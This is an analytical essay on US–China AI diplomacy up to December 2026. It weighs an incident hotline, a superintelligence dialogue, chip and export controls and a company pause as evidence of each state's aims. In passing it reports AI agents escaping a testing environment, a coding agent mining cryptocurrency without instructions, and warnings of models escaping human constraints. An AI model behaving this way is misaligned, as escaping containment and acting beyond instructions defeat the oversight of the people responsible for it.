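The fourth step, declaring data centres, is the first that a state with a secret programme would find dangerous. The other side could expose a false declaration by comparing it with satellite images, sales records and power use. Honest states would also take a risk, because an attacker could use the list to choose targets. The two sides could reduce that risk by exchanging lists simultaneously and promising not to attack the listed sites. They should also keep AI data centres away from sensitive military bases, as Harack and colleagues recommend, so that later inspectors would see less that was unrelated to the agreement.

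At the fifth step, a state accepts continuous checks on its known data centres. An expansionist state might still agree if it had a large hidden site or expected to build one, so the rival should look at how the state handles undeclared chips. Helping to trace missing shipments would count in its favour, while a long dispute over which chips the rules cover would be reason for caution, though not proof of cheating.

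Only the last step takes away most of what an expansionist state wants. Both sides would have to lower their limits at the same time, because requiring one to disclose or disarm first would repeat the dispute over the Baruch Plan. They would also have to reach this step before either was close to a decisive lead.

Governments may therefore need to prepare several steps at once. They could design recording devices and trace old chips while the hotline is still new, without yet promising to accept limits. This would speed up the sequence, but each side would have less time to learn from the other's behaviour before the next commitment.

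The order also leaves the hardest disagreements until late. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American proposal left out the restrictions on chip exports. The omission makes a first agreement easier, but the two governments can't postpone the subject indefinitely. Chinese leaders are unlikely to accept a limit on training that preserves an American lead in chips, and American leaders are unlikely to relax the restrictions until they can see how China uses the chips it has. Checked declarations and inspections could connect the two demands. Washington might allow more exports to data centres that inspectors could monitor, and withdraw the permission if China removed the equipment. Beijing would gain access to more chips for each site it opened, and Washington would learn whether China valued the chips enough to use them under monitoring.

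## What the United States and China have signalled about AI up to December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to the first of these steps, an incident hotline, and to talks that could lead to the second. An expansionist state would have given up little by making any of these agreements. In the same months, both governments moved to restrict technology that the other might want, and the American president talked of winning the race.

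### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden declared that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. An expansionist leader would lose nothing by agreeing, because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war without permission. Neither side can check whether the other keeps the promise, because that would require inspecting the other's nuclear command systems. The promise also allows countries to use AI to warn of an attack, pick targets and recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order.

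Both governments still treat the statement as common ground. Shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) predicted that they might simply reassert it. The statement shows that the two governments fear the same accident, but it gives very little evidence of how either would use a lead in AI.

The official AI talks of 2024 achieved less. According to the same article, they failed partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. Seth Center, who led the American team, complained that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not suit such a new subject. An American official could take the scripts as a sign that Beijing had no interest in limits, but the delegates may have lacked the authority to say more, since several Chinese agencies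 share responsibility for AI.

### China's world AI organisation

China has made its most ambitious offers to the whole world. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries formed the World Artificial Intelligence Co-operation Organisation, based in Shanghai. Most of China's partners come from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China also wants the United Nations at the centre of what foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

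These offers are weak evidence of peaceful intent. A founding member gains influence over standards and closer ties with countries that may buy its technology, and an expansionist state would want both. Anyone can confirm which states have joined, but membership doesn't show what Chinese laboratories are building. China's sponsorship would be more convincing if China let the organisation inspect its most advanced laboratories.

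Washington has been dismissive of global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, says that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. This refusal is weak evidence about American aims. A Chinese analyst might conclude that Washington wants no limits on its lead, but a peaceful American government could also refuse because it dislikes international regulation or distrusts a body based in its rival's territory.

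In November 2026 the United States formed its own group by signing an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Mao Ning, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive "small circles" (Zeng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: Both Sides Are in Communication About a China–US Summit*). Each government presents its own group as cooperation and objects to the other's.

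### From the May agreement to the September talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* records that he and Xi agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. American officials hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's return visit in September. Their priority was a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. After several delays, the two sides instead included AI in trade talks in New York on 20 September.

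Agreeing to talk required little sacrifice, and both sides had selfish reasons to do it. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Suspicion about motives also made agreeing to talk unlikely to reassure the other side. Chinese state media and commentators saw the American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead, while American officials alleged that China was sending spies to unofficial meetings between academics and retired officials.

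China's choice of conditions was more revealing. It had often asked Washington to ease its chip controls before it would discuss AI, yet it joined the September talks and agreed to continue the dialogue without any public easing. This resembles dropping a joker, the clause that kept Cold War disarmament plans from succeeding. However, an adviser to the Chinese government offers a less generous explanation in *Deep mutual distrust*. Chinese laboratories had released several impressive models since April, so Beijing might no longer feel the need to link the two subjects. An expansionist government might also have dropped the condition if it had grown more confident.

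### One agreement, two texts

Trump and Xi began meeting in Washington on 24 September. Their governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House's account is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
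|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept calling it AI. Trump uses the term as a new name for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. An official who took the American text literally might think the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

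The word "incident" is a bigger problem than "super intelligence" because neither text defines it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. A government that wanted to hide a failure could say the agreement did not cover it. Its rival would know the failure had gone unreported only if it had learned of it some other way.

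A good definition would have to settle whether the channel covers events like these two recent ones. OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped their testing environment, and a Chinese internet regulator responded in September with a warning about "extreme loss of control". A year earlier, the Chinese company Alibaba had disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions. If the channel covered both events, each government would have to give its rival embarrassing news about a national champion. Sharing that news before the company published anything would be modest evidence of good faith.

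Chinese state media have suggested stricter rules than either text contains. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The last item matters most, because a penalty would turn reporting from a courtesy into a commitment with consequences for breaking it. However, the commentary was not an offer that Washington could accept.

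The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). As with the hotline, an expansionist state would sign the memorandum too, so signing it would not be evidence of peaceful intent.

### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *When Will the China–US AI Dialogue Hold Its First Meeting?*. On 24 November Caixin's *What Should the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (2026) still described the next exchange as set for November.

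Trump and Xi discussed AI in person in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. In a speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be a small version of the second step, but neither Bessent's later comments nor the Chinese account of the meeting reports that it happened or mentions a separate round of the dialogue.

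If the governments missed their deadline, the delay alone would be weak evidence of their aims. The presidents had just talked, and they planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Repeated postponements with no new date would be more worrying.

The main result Bessent claimed from Shenzhen was an agreement on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), both sides accepted that neither should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control", but mentions no agreement about military decisions.

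That gap matters because a public promise constrains a government only if the government admits making it. If China later built weapons that could start a major attack on their own, it could say that it had never accepted Bessent's version. American officials may have described the talks accurately, and China may simply prefer general language, but a joint text would have been a more credible signal than a television interview by one side.

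### Chip controls and talk of winning

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. By one estimate, China already has only about one-seventh of the United States' computing power. Chips and export controls remained in dispute when the presidents parted (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

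Washington can present the controls as self-defence. A Chinese military model trained on American chips could help attack the United States. Bessent described an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. But the controls also hold back Chinese hospitals, universities and shops. Beijing can't tell which effect Washington wants most, so it faces the issue ambiguity that Yoder describes.

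The limit on rented computing is especially hard to interpret. The owner of an overseas data centre can cut off a Chinese customer at any time, which is impossible once chips have been shipped to China. A government worried only about military use might therefore prefer renting to selling. But data-centre owners can't yet reliably check what their customers are training, so the same government might still want to limit renting.

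Trump's words support the more alarming interpretation. In September, he rejected a proposal to slow AI development, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He was also reluctant to add new guardrails, for fear of losing American leadership. These remarks commit him to nothing and are partly for a domestic audience, but they are still awkward for American diplomats.

The new chip limits could outweigh the military agreement as evidence of US intentions. Suppose a Chinese analyst begins the week of the summit thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the United States is security-seeking rather than expansionist. The analyst thinks a security-seeking United States is 1.1 times as likely as an expansionist one to make the agreement. If the analyst also thinks an expansionist United States is 1.5 times as likely as a security-seeking one to impose the chip limits, the estimate falls to 42 percent over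 the week. If the analyst thinks both are equally likely to impose them, it rises to 52 percent.

The United States still lets China buy the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, with a licence. Bessent said that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply. That choice is also ambiguous, because a government has good reason to stop depending on its rival's chips whether it fears a sudden cut-off or expects to start a confrontation.

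### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

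The draft's details only partly fit that explanation. It exempts technology that developers have already published, so it does nothing about the misuse of existing open models. It restricts the deployment of listed models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign criminal could therefore still use a powerful Chinese model online, although its developer could at least watch for abuse and cut the user off.

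American officials could see the draft as retaliation, or as an attempt to keep Chinese advances out of foreign hands. Chinese officials could reply that they are copying American practice. The similarity should make each side more cautious in judging the other, because if Beijing's controls are compatible with peaceful aims, American controls might be too.

| Measure | How it could be defensive | How it could be hostile | Evidence that would help |
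|---|---|---|---|
| American limits on chips and rented computing | They slow the development of Chinese military and hacking models | They keep the whole Chinese economy behind | Whether Washington would relax them for sites open to inspection |
| China's low demand for H200 chips | It reduces the harm from a sudden cut-off | It prepares China for a confrontation | Whether China would let outsiders count its domestic chips |
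| China's draft controls on AI exports | They keep dangerous technology from criminals | They deny advances to rivals and create a means of pressure | Whether licences depend on the intended use or on the buyer's nationality |
| Military AI programmes on both sides | They prevent the other side from gaining an advantage | They prepare a first strike | Whether the systems are useful mainly for attack |

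Neither government has offered to limit its military AI programmes beyond the principle of human involvement. Both armed forces already buy AI from private companies, and in September Anthropic alleged that users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans into Claude. If true, this would confirm that the Chinese military wants good AI tools, but it would not show what the weapons were for.

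### The sceptical case

*Deep mutual distrust* gives the fullest argument for expecting little from the talks. Its evidence comes largely from two tense weeks before the summit. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry defended the technique as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished the laboratories. On 13 September the Chinese intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, wrote that "certain countries" could now use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

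The article argues that each side is suspicious of AI safety as a topic. Beijing worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead, and it has long avoided bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, doubted that the two governments would get beyond a statement of principles and said that progress "might also need some accident or crisis".

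The forecast was about half right. The joint working group did not appear, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. But the two governments did create a dialogue and an incident channel, which is more than the parallel statements the article predicted. Mutual distrust evidently does not prevent agreements that require little of either side, but whether it would prevent more demanding ones has not yet been tested.

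### The hopeful case

Chinese writers have been more optimistic, at least in public. Fudan CGAIG (2026) wrote after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". The China Economic Net commentary *Jointly Promoting the Healthy and Orderly Development of Global AI* (2026) urged both countries to abandon zero-sum thinking and keep AI "controlled by people and serving people". It also criticised technology and trade barriers. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

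Making these statements required no sacrifice, and official media have reason to praise an agreement that Xi made. Chinese institutions increasingly describe the loss of human control as a danger to China itself, which is a stronger reason for hope. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement.

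In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

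The essay is better evidence than a diplomat's speech because *Qiushi* is used to instruct party members as well as to address foreigners. It would be odd for the leadership to teach officials to take the danger seriously if it thought the danger was a foreign trick to slow China down. However, an expansionist state would also want to keep control of its own AI. The essay therefore suggests that Beijing sincerely wants to prevent accidents, but it gives much less evidence of what Beijing would do with an advanced system that obeyed it.

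That interest may be enough to make the dialogue useful. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency forces the two governments to improvise. Neither side has to believe the other is peaceful for such contact to help, since a warning about an escaped model would be valuable even from an enemy.

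### What a company's pause reveals

American companies have also shown restraint, and Beijing has been suspicious of it. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown of AI development, and Chinese state media denounced the proposal as a ploy to delay China. They had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and close its access to foreign data centres. A slowdown on those terms would have left China further behind.

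In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei later announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This was a concrete action, and it did not depend on China doing the same. But smaller-scale research continued, and foreign observers cannot easily confirm what the company's computers are doing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

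The pause is even weaker evidence about the American government, because the government did not order it. Suppose that 95 percent of security-seeking governments and 85 percent of expansionist ones would let a company pause this briefly. A rival that was 50 percent confident that the American government's aims were peaceful would become 53 percent confident after the pause. A pause would be a signal from the state if the government required it of every developer, including those working for the armed forces, and let outsiders confirm it.

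Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public, including people in China, from criminals. A Chinese analyst might still notice that a stronger model would then exist only inside an American company, where the American government might be able to use it. A company can stop selling a technology while it continues to build it, and a rival has more reason to fear the technology's development than its sale.

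### Britain's Manchester Compact

Some of these suspicions might weaken if a third country made the offer. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

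Britain is an imperfect sponsor. Beijing may doubt that an American ally's terms are neutral, and Washington has already asked the G20 to leave AI alone. But with a British text, neither government would have to accept its rival's plan, so reactive devaluation (discounting a proposal because a rival made it) would be less of an obstacle. Both would also have the same words to sign, which the September accounts did not give them.

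Washington and Beijing have both endorsed human control and agreed in principle to report incidents, so accepting those parts of the compact would reveal almost nothing new about their intentions. Accepting the independent checks could reveal more. As with domestic AI laws, how much would depend on whether the checks covered military projects or only commercial products.
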